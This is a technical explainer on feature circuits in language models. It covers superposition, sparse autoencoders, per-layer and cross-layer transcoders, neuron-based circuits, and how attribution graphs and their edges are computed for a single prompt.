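# Feature circuits in language models: tracing how a short answer is produced

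## What a feature circuit is

A feature circuit is a map of what happens inside a language model between the text it receives and the next piece of text it produces. The units on the map are features, which are learned patterns of internal activity. Many features match a concept that a person can name, such as "Texas" or "the name of a sport". The lines between features show which ones raise or lower the activity of others, and how these effects add up until one output scores higher than the rest. Tracing feature circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the procedure a trained network follows from its numbers, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

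### One prompt through a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, networks that take in text and score every possible next item. GPT-2 small, an early transformer from OpenAI, is a convenient example because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced in detail how it finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

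Software first splits the sentence into tokens, the words, word pieces or symbols that a model reads and writes one at a time. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Its value at any point is the starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. Circuit tracing relies on the stream being a sum, which lets researchers ask how much each part contributed to it.

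Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, and each head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit compares the current position with each position up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern. Its OV circuit determines what the head carries across from the positions it attends to. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

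$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ make up the OV circuit. Two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The model computes $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$ for every $j$, up to a constant scaling factor, and then normalises the results.

In the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues found three heads late in the network that attend from the final "to" back to the names. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and they copy whichever name they attend to. They attend more to "Mary" because earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and shift attention away from it.

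The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It contains neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector back to the stream in proportion to the result. Wang and colleagues left these layers out of their circuit. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm to performance on the task, but removing all of these later layers left GPT-2 small unable to do it, so the circuit was missing a good part of the computation.

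After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one logit per token in its vocabulary. A logit is a token's score before the model converts it to a probability. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 logits. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so a gap of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model then outputs a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

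### Why single neurons are poor units

Making every neuron a node in a map of the network's computation works only some of the time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identified neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, that respond to curves at one particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads seen from any side. But it also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. That neuron responded separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts, not to some subtle resemblance among them.

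Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider individually. The problem is worse in language models, where neurons with a single meaning seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

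Superposition is the usual explanation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activity (a particular combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, an active feature produces a faint false signal along neighbouring directions, which is called interference. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

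Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If these five vectors have length one, a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, which the network can remove by subtracting a constant and setting negative values to zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states more generally that the features represented in this toy network can all stay perpendicular as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions, and that they have to overlap if they do.

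The toy paper called it very unclear how far this carries over to full-sized models. More direct evidence comes from InceptionV1, which has a clean car detector in one layer and, in the next, spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Even so, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which prefers learned features, accepts that MLP neurons can serve as the units and still give useful insights. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests a stronger defence of neurons.

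### Features that promote and features that suppress

The definition of "feature" is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three options. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a network may track something real that nobody has noticed yet. The paper leans towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

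In circuit tracing, a feature is a unit that a second network learns from the language model's activity. A penalty during training keeps most of these units inactive at any moment. Each feature reads along one direction of the residual stream and writes along one or more others, and its activation is a number that is zero on most text. A researcher labels the feature after looking at passages where it is active, but the label is a guess and may be wrong or too coarse.

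One feature promotes another when it raises the other's activation, and suppresses it when it lowers that activation. A feature can also promote or suppress a token by raising or lowering its logit. Ameisen and colleagues gave the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to a small 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Features related to basketball promote the token "basketball" and suppress "football". Other features, which the words "plays" and "sport" activate, promote the names of several sports. They help explain why the answer is a sport, while the basketball features explain which one.

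Suppression can weaken a feature without switching it off. Suppose a feature becomes active above a threshold of 1, and receives +5 from one source and −2 from another. It is still active, but at 3 instead of 5. Parts of a model can even suppress the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads that reliably lower the score of the name they attend to. They speculate that this is a form of hedging, which limits the training penalty for confident wrong answers.

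### What an attribution graph answers

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Wang and colleagues instead used whole attention heads as the nodes. The nodes of a feature circuit are features, as in the first definition, so it is finer-grained than a circuit of heads.

Researchers now usually draw a feature circuit as an attribution graph. Each graph is meant to explain the logit of one output token, called the target token, on a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active at each position, the prompt tokens, the logits of the most likely outputs, and error nodes, which represent the part of the model's activity that the features don't reproduce. Each edge has a number for how much one node adds to or subtracts from another on that prompt.

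A feature circuit explains only why a particular model favoured a particular token after a particular text. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", which happens to be one token. If it had been two, the second would have needed its own graph. A different prompt activates different features, even when the question has the same form. Another model, with its own weights and features, may not reach the same answer by the same route.

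The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why attention moved it. In addition, the graph describes a substitute model built from features, which may reach the right output through different steps than the original model. Any explanation drawn from the graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers need to test on the original model.

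Short answers suit a tool like this because a single token decides the answer. Whether the model says "Mary" or "John" depends on which of two logits is higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task in GPT-2 small, chose it partly because a single-token answer is easy to score. For a paragraph-long answer, the model runs a new forward pass for every token, and its input soon includes its own earlier output, so no single graph covers the whole answer. Size is also a difficulty, because on the order of a hundred features are active at each token position and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

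A graph can be hard to read even when the answer is short. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter.

### How the method developed

Olah and colleagues described the first circuits in 2020, in vision models. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers, where attention heads were the natural unit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) examined heads that continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, these heads promote B after the next A. The 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task followed in November 2022, and the researchers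 who found it believed it was the largest end-to-end account of a natural behaviour in a language model up to then. Features in the present sense date from October 2023, when Anthropic researchers reported in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that they had extracted them from a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features.

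In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) connected features into causal graphs and used the graphs to improve a classifier by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to its task. In an MLP layer, a path from one feature to the next runs through a great many neurons, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a sparse substitute for the layer, called a transcoder, and traced paths through that. They studied models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published attribution graphs for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Most of the well-known case studies concern Haiku, and their findings are about that model, not its successors. Two months later Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced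 a public code library, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia, that lets anyone draw such graphs for small open models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### The work, step by step

1. Researchers choose the units, usually by training a network of sparse features that can stand in for the model's MLP layers.
2. They run the model on one prompt, pick a target token, and compute how much each active feature adds to or subtracts from the later ones and the target's logit.
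3. Where the answer turns on which words the model attends to, they study the attention patterns separately.
4. They cut the graph down to the nodes and edges that matter most for the target token, label the features that remain, and group those that play the same role.
5. They change features inside the original model and check whether its output, and its other features, respond as the graph predicts.
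6. They compare prompts to find out whether the mechanism belongs to a whole task or only to the sentence they started from.

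## Choosing the units to trace

A graph can only show influences between its nodes, so the choice of unit limits what researchers can trace. They have four main options: raw neurons, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, per-layer transcoder features and cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features. Raw neurons are already part of the model, while the three kinds of features come from a second network that somebody has to train before anyone can draw a graph.

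### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

An SAE works on the vector at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Its encoder computes an activation for each of thousands of features, and most of these activations are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its activation and adds up the results. Training penalises both feature activity and the difference between this sum and the original vector.

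The benefit is that the units are easier to name. In a common automated test, a language model predicts a unit's activity from a short description of it. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE features do much better than neurons on this test, even when the test counts only the most active neurons in a layer.

However, an SAE decomposes a state of the model, and a circuit consists of steps from one state to the next. Suppose one SAE describes the vector going into an MLP layer and another describes the vector coming out. Any path from a feature on one side to a feature on the other runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Take a neuron whose output is max(0, *a* + *b* − 3), where *a* and *b* are the activations of two features. Raising *a* from 0 to 2 changes nothing if *b* is 0, but raises the output by 2 if *b* is 3. The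 size of *a*'s effect therefore depends on what else is active.

Dunefsky and colleagues put this in terms of gradients. Let $z$ be the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ that of the later one and $y$ the output of the MLP layer between them. A standard estimate of the earlier feature's effect is

$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor, the slope of the MLP layer, changes from one input to the next. An experiment on one sentence might therefore show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. Averaging over many sentences doesn't solve the problem, since the average doesn't describe any particular sentence.

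### How a transcoder makes effects linear

A transcoder has almost the same parts as an SAE but a different training target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the vector going into the layer and $z$ is the list of feature activations. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is one feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads from $x$, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes to the output. The terms $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are constants. Training minimises the squared distance between $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ and the layer's true output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations.

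Once the transcoder stands in for the layer, nobody needs to pass through the original neurons. An active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. If $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of a feature $j$ in a later layer, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token position is

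$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The number in brackets is the virtual weight between the two features. It depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same on every prompt. If it is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, feature $j$ receives 2, and doubling the activation doubles the contribution. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature, which adds up its inputs and stays at zero unless the sum clears its threshold. The sum before the threshold is linear only as long as researchers also hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed.

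Researchers can learn something about a feature from fixed weights, without running any text. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens would activate it directly. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames.

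This gain seems to come with little loss of interpretability. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the same researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. With samples this small, the result supports only the conclusion that the two kinds are about equally interpretable. Training them also takes a similar amount of compute, because an SAE and a transcoder with the same number of features have the same number of parameters.

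Unlike SAEs, transcoders can reach the right output by different steps from the model's own. Anthropic researchers illustrated this with the absolute value of a number, which two neurons can compute exactly, one by passing on positive numbers and the other by passing on negative numbers with the sign reversed. Even for a problem this simple, a transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the one in the network it imitates.

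### Cross-layer transcoders

Training a separate transcoder for each layer often produces near-duplicate features. Many transformers strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer, because the residual stream grows and older signals would otherwise fade relative to newer ones. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time this happens. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

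A CLT lets one feature do the work of the whole chain. The feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the features of layer $\ell$ read and $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds their encoder vectors. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then predicts the output of the MLP layer at $\ell$ by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

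$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors with which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the predictions are from the true MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$, over all $L$ layers:

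$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The sparsity loss charges for active features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. If the penalty left out this length, a feature could avoid it by pairing a tiny activation with very long decoder vectors. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how much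 sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

In their largest run on the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained 10 million features, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they trained 30 million features, with an error of 21.7% and 235 active features per token. A researcher studying one token therefore has to consider fewer than one in 100,000 features on average, but by this measure the CLT misses about a fifth of what Haiku's MLP layers do.

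A harder test is to run the whole model with the features in place of its MLP layers. In an 18-layer model, this replacement left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the researchers excluded easy tokens by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers still build up in later ones, so researchers adjust the replacement model to each prompt before they trace anything in it.

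The clearest advantage of CLTs is shorter paths. With 10 million features of each type in the 18-layer model, the average path from the prompt tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths have fewer links to interpret, and a missing feature is less likely to break them.

The same shortcut can hide real steps. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies the problem in a toy model built from logical operations, where the true circuit is known. In that model, a CLT can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same outputs. The sparsity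 penalty encourages this because a feature for an intermediate step adds to the penalty, and an early feature can write straight to the late layer instead. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggested sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. A step's absence from a CLT graph is therefore only weak evidence, on its own, that the model skips it.

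### What training costs

The extra decoder vectors mean that CLTs take more compute to train. In a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, or roughly nine times as many for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues still found that CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders given the same training compute, because they needed far fewer features to reach a given quality.

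They also estimated the computation needed for two of Google's open models. Training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which is roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the estimate rises to 6.9 × 10²¹ operations and about 3,844 hours. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its CLT needs 18 times as much computation because the number of features and the amount of training text also increase.

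These figures don't include storage, which can be an obstacle for a university group because training requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer for every training token. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) describes an open library that stores these activations at lower precision and compresses them. For Llama-3.2-1B and 300 million tokens, this reduced the data from about 20 terabytes to about 4, although the lower precision introduced a 12.5% error into the stored values. Training with about a million features (65,536 at each of 16 layers) took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. CLTs trained with the library explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. A group with one well-equipped server can now train a CLT for a small model, but *CLT-Forge* still lists the expense of training and analysis among the method's main limitations.

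### The case for neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons, setting every activation below a threshold to zero. By their measures, both kinds of transcoder did far better than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues object that this comparison was not like-for-like, because nobody had tested features and neurons with the same tracing method.

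First, Arora and colleagues measure each neuron's activation where the nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately, before the MLP layer mixes the neurons' contributions together. Earlier comparisons had often used the layer's output, which comes after the mixing. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replace integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs (ten in their tests), with RelP. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the prompt, and then needs only one backward pass to score every neuron.

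The test was subject-verb agreement, on a benchmark from Marks and colleagues. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They set all neurons outside the circuit to their average activation and checked whether the logit gap between the two verbs remained. Then they set the neurons inside the circuit to their averages instead and checked whether the gap disappeared. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and both tests gave nearly perfect scores with about 200. At that size, the neuron circuits were as sparse as circuits built from SAE features.

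Arora and colleagues also traced 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. For the Dallas question, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital. One "say a capital" neuron had a consistent role across questions, and rescaling it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50.

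These are causal effects, obtained without training a dictionary (the usual name for a set of learned features). But a person selected the readable part of the Dallas circuit, which is less than a tenth of what the tracing returned. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily. Their numerical comparison was with SAEs, not CLTs.

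*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features were copies of single neurons. Each copy reads and writes along nearly the same directions as its neuron and is active on much the same tokens. In the later layers, these copies made up more than half of all feature activity.

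The remaining features were much less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and around half of those were copies of neurons. They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. The neuron copies alone matched the layer's response as closely as the full transcoder did, while all the other features together showed almost no match. A claim about the model is therefore poorly supported if it relies on a node that would disappear when the transcoder is retrained.

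Transcoders still had some advantages. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for a unit that responded to the phrase itself. The best transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and neurons for almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their highest activations, but harder at moderate ones. When Gemma 3 4B was given a prompt about the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. Copies of neurons were also much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked mainly with per-layer transcoders, so it is unclear how far their results apply to CLTs.

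### Features that are too narrow

Even a stable unit may be too specific for the question. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. The larger the CLT, the narrower its features tended to be, which researchers call feature splitting. The separate "during" features may each have a clear meaning, such as a particular kind of context for the word, but anyone asking how the model comes to say "during" has to combine them.

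Feature absorption is a related fault, in which a narrow feature replaces a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. For example, a feature for US cities may not activate on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. A researcher who labels it "US cities" will wrongly expect it to appear on a prompt about New York. A smaller dictionary reduces splitting but captures less of the model's computation. Researchers usually group related features by hand, which is slow and makes it harder to compare prompts.

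Quantities that vary continuously cause a different difficulty. Text with a fixed line width has a line break wherever the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a model must track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, the archival version of a study first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They used a weakly causal crosscoder, a relative of the CLT, with 10 million features, ten of which tracked the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and so on, with two usually active at once.

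Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features act as markers along this curve, and the relative strength of neighbouring features gives the position between them. To check that the model uses the curve, they substituted a different count within those six dimensions, and the model's decision to break the line changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions hurt predictions noticeably only where the next token was a line break.

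A feature graph of this process has separate nodes for different ranges of a single number, and separate edges between them. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of reading such a graph a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly is simpler, but it takes a lot of a researcher's time and works best when someone already suspects which quantity to look for. The team still relied on features to make progress. Their first attempt to study the task, without a graph, made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

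The dictionary may not be the only cause of the slicing. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight transcoder features with clear peaks at certain positions in a line, and seven of them followed the response of a single neuron, so in that model, at least, the neurons already divide the line into ranges.

### Matching the unit to the question

Neurons are the obvious units to start with when tracing a small open model. They need no training, and using them avoids the error introduced by replacing a layer with an imperfect copy. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 of the most active neurons per layer and treating positive and negative activations of the same neuron as separate units. However, the resulting graph has hundreds of nodes, many of them hard to name, and is unlikely to include a unit for something as specific as a two-word phrase.

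SAEs are suited to studying what information is present at one point in the model, or what happens when researchers remove it. They are a poor choice for tracing a signal through MLP layers if the explanation has to hold for more than one prompt.

Per-layer transcoders are useful for studying the order of steps in a computation. Each feature writes only to its own layer's output, so a computation with many steps also has many steps in the graph. Trained transcoders already exist for several families of open models, so researchers can often avoid the compute needed to train their own.

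A cross-layer transcoder is worth the effort when a group plans to trace many prompts in one model and wants readable graphs. If the number of intermediate steps is in dispute, it makes sense to also trace the same prompt with per-layer transcoders or neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four. They say this in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP blocks on each token. Most of the leading open models are now of this type.

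## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Given a set of transcoders for a model, software can compute an attribution graph for a short prompt within minutes, but a researcher has to choose a prompt and a target token that make the graph worth reading.

### Choosing the prompt and the target token

The prompt should stop just before the token that determines the answer. "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is a good prompt because the name of the sport comes next, and the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. If the prompt ended at "plays", the next token might be "for", and the graph would show little about how the model produces "basketball".

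Sometimes the best target is a less obvious word, such as the article before a noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is" and traced the article that came next. "An" fits "accountant" but not "bookkeeper", so a graph for "an" can show whether features for "accountant" are already active before the model writes the article, as they were in the version with 14 billion parameters.

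The prompt must also lead the model to answer straight away. Hanna and Ameisen put one completed sentence of the same kind before each test sentence, because otherwise the models produced tokens other than the answer. For sums such as 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues added the prefix "calc:", which made the 18-layer model much more accurate. This extra text adds its own tokens and features to the graph.

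The software then runs the model once on the prompt. It records the input and output of every MLP layer at every position, along with the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the final logits. The transcoders turn the recorded MLP inputs into a list of active features.

### The local replacement model

A replacement model that runs on features alone often gives a different answer from the original model, in which case it can't explain the original's answer. Researchers therefore fit the replacement model to the prompt, which produces a local replacement model.

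First, they add back what the features miss. If $y^{\ell}$ is the true output of the MLP layer at $\ell$ for one token position and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's prediction of it, the error is

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The local replacement model adds this vector to the prediction as a constant, so each layer's output is again exactly right and errors can't build up across layers.

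Second, they fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values recorded on the prompt. Before each attention or MLP part reads the residual stream, the original model divides the stream's vector by a measure of its overall size. The local replacement model always divides by the recorded number instead.

The local replacement model now has the same logits as the original model on this prompt. It would give wrong logits on any other prompt, because its error terms and attention patterns come from this one.

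The exact match is guaranteed regardless of how good the features are. If a transcoder had no active features, the error would equal the whole MLP output and the logits would still agree. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction from replacement, which error terms make easy to confuse. Reconstruction is how closely the features reproduce each MLP output, and replacement is how closely the model's predictions match the original's when it runs on features alone. Their transcoders had reconstruction errors in the same range as their sparse neuron methods, but running the model on transcoder features alone changed its predictions much more than any of the neuron methods did. They argue that replacement matters more, because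 a good substitute should explain the behaviour by itself and respond to changes as the original does.

### Four kinds of nodes

| Node | What it represents | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding node | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature node | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error node | The part of one MLP layer's output, at one position, that the features miss | No | Yes |
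| Output node | The logit of one candidate next token | Yes | No |

A feature that is active at three positions has three nodes, because it may have different causes and effects at each. The graph usually also has several output nodes. Hanna and Ameisen included the most likely next tokens until their probabilities added up to 0.95, or the ten most likely tokens if that was fewer.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops at them. This matters little when they account for a small part of the activity, but for some prompts they account for almost all of it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had activated the features related to refusal. The transcoder probably fit poorly because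 the prompt was unlike most of its training text.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B that takes images as well as text. Its definition of the graph includes the other three kinds of nodes but leaves out error nodes. This makes the graph tidier but removes the most direct sign of how much the features fail to capture.

### Computing the edges

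An edge measures the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. If the source is a feature with activation $a_s$, the edge is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's input, summed over every linear path between them. A linear path runs only through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads. A path that passes through another feature counts as two edges instead of one.

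Write $d_s$ for the direction in which the source feature writes and $e_t$ for the direction in which the target reads. With per-layer transcoders, and leaving out the constant factors from normalisation,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} e_t^{T} M_p \, d_s$$

Here $p$ runs over the linear paths, and $M_p$ is the product of the steps along path $p$. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A step through an attention head from position $j$ to position $i$ multiplies the vector by $A_{ij} W_O W_V$, where $A_{ij}$ is the recorded attention weight. A cross-layer feature writes in a different direction at each layer, so its edge also sums over the paths from every layer it writes to before the target.

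When both features are at the same position, one path goes straight along the residual stream and contributes the virtual weight, $e_t \cdot d_s$, which is the same on every prompt. Between different positions, every path passes through at least one attention head, so the weight depends on the prompt. Suppose the source has an activation of 4, a single head gives its position an attention weight of 0.5, and $e_t^T W_O W_V d_s$ is 0.6. The edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. On a prompt where the head gives that position an attention weight of 0.1, the same activation yields an edge of 0.24.

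The graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" has examples of attention edges. Features for "Digital" are active at that word, and attention heads carry their output to the last position, where it activates features that promote a word part with D in the right place. The features for each word also have direct edges to the logit of "DAG", which run through attention heads but not through any later feature.

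For an embedding or error node, the calculation uses the node's own vector in place of $a_s d_s$. The input to a feature, before its threshold, is then the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s \to t}$$

Some transcoders also add a constant bias. Each edge is a share of a known total, so a researcher can see whether a feature's activity comes from one strong source or dozens of weak ones.

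The software works backwards from the output, because computing every path separately would take far too long. It starts at the end of the network with the direction that the target logit reads and runs a backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to find how an output depends on earlier quantities. One pass gives the weights of all the edges into that logit. The software then repeats the calculation for each active feature, starting from the direction that feature reads.

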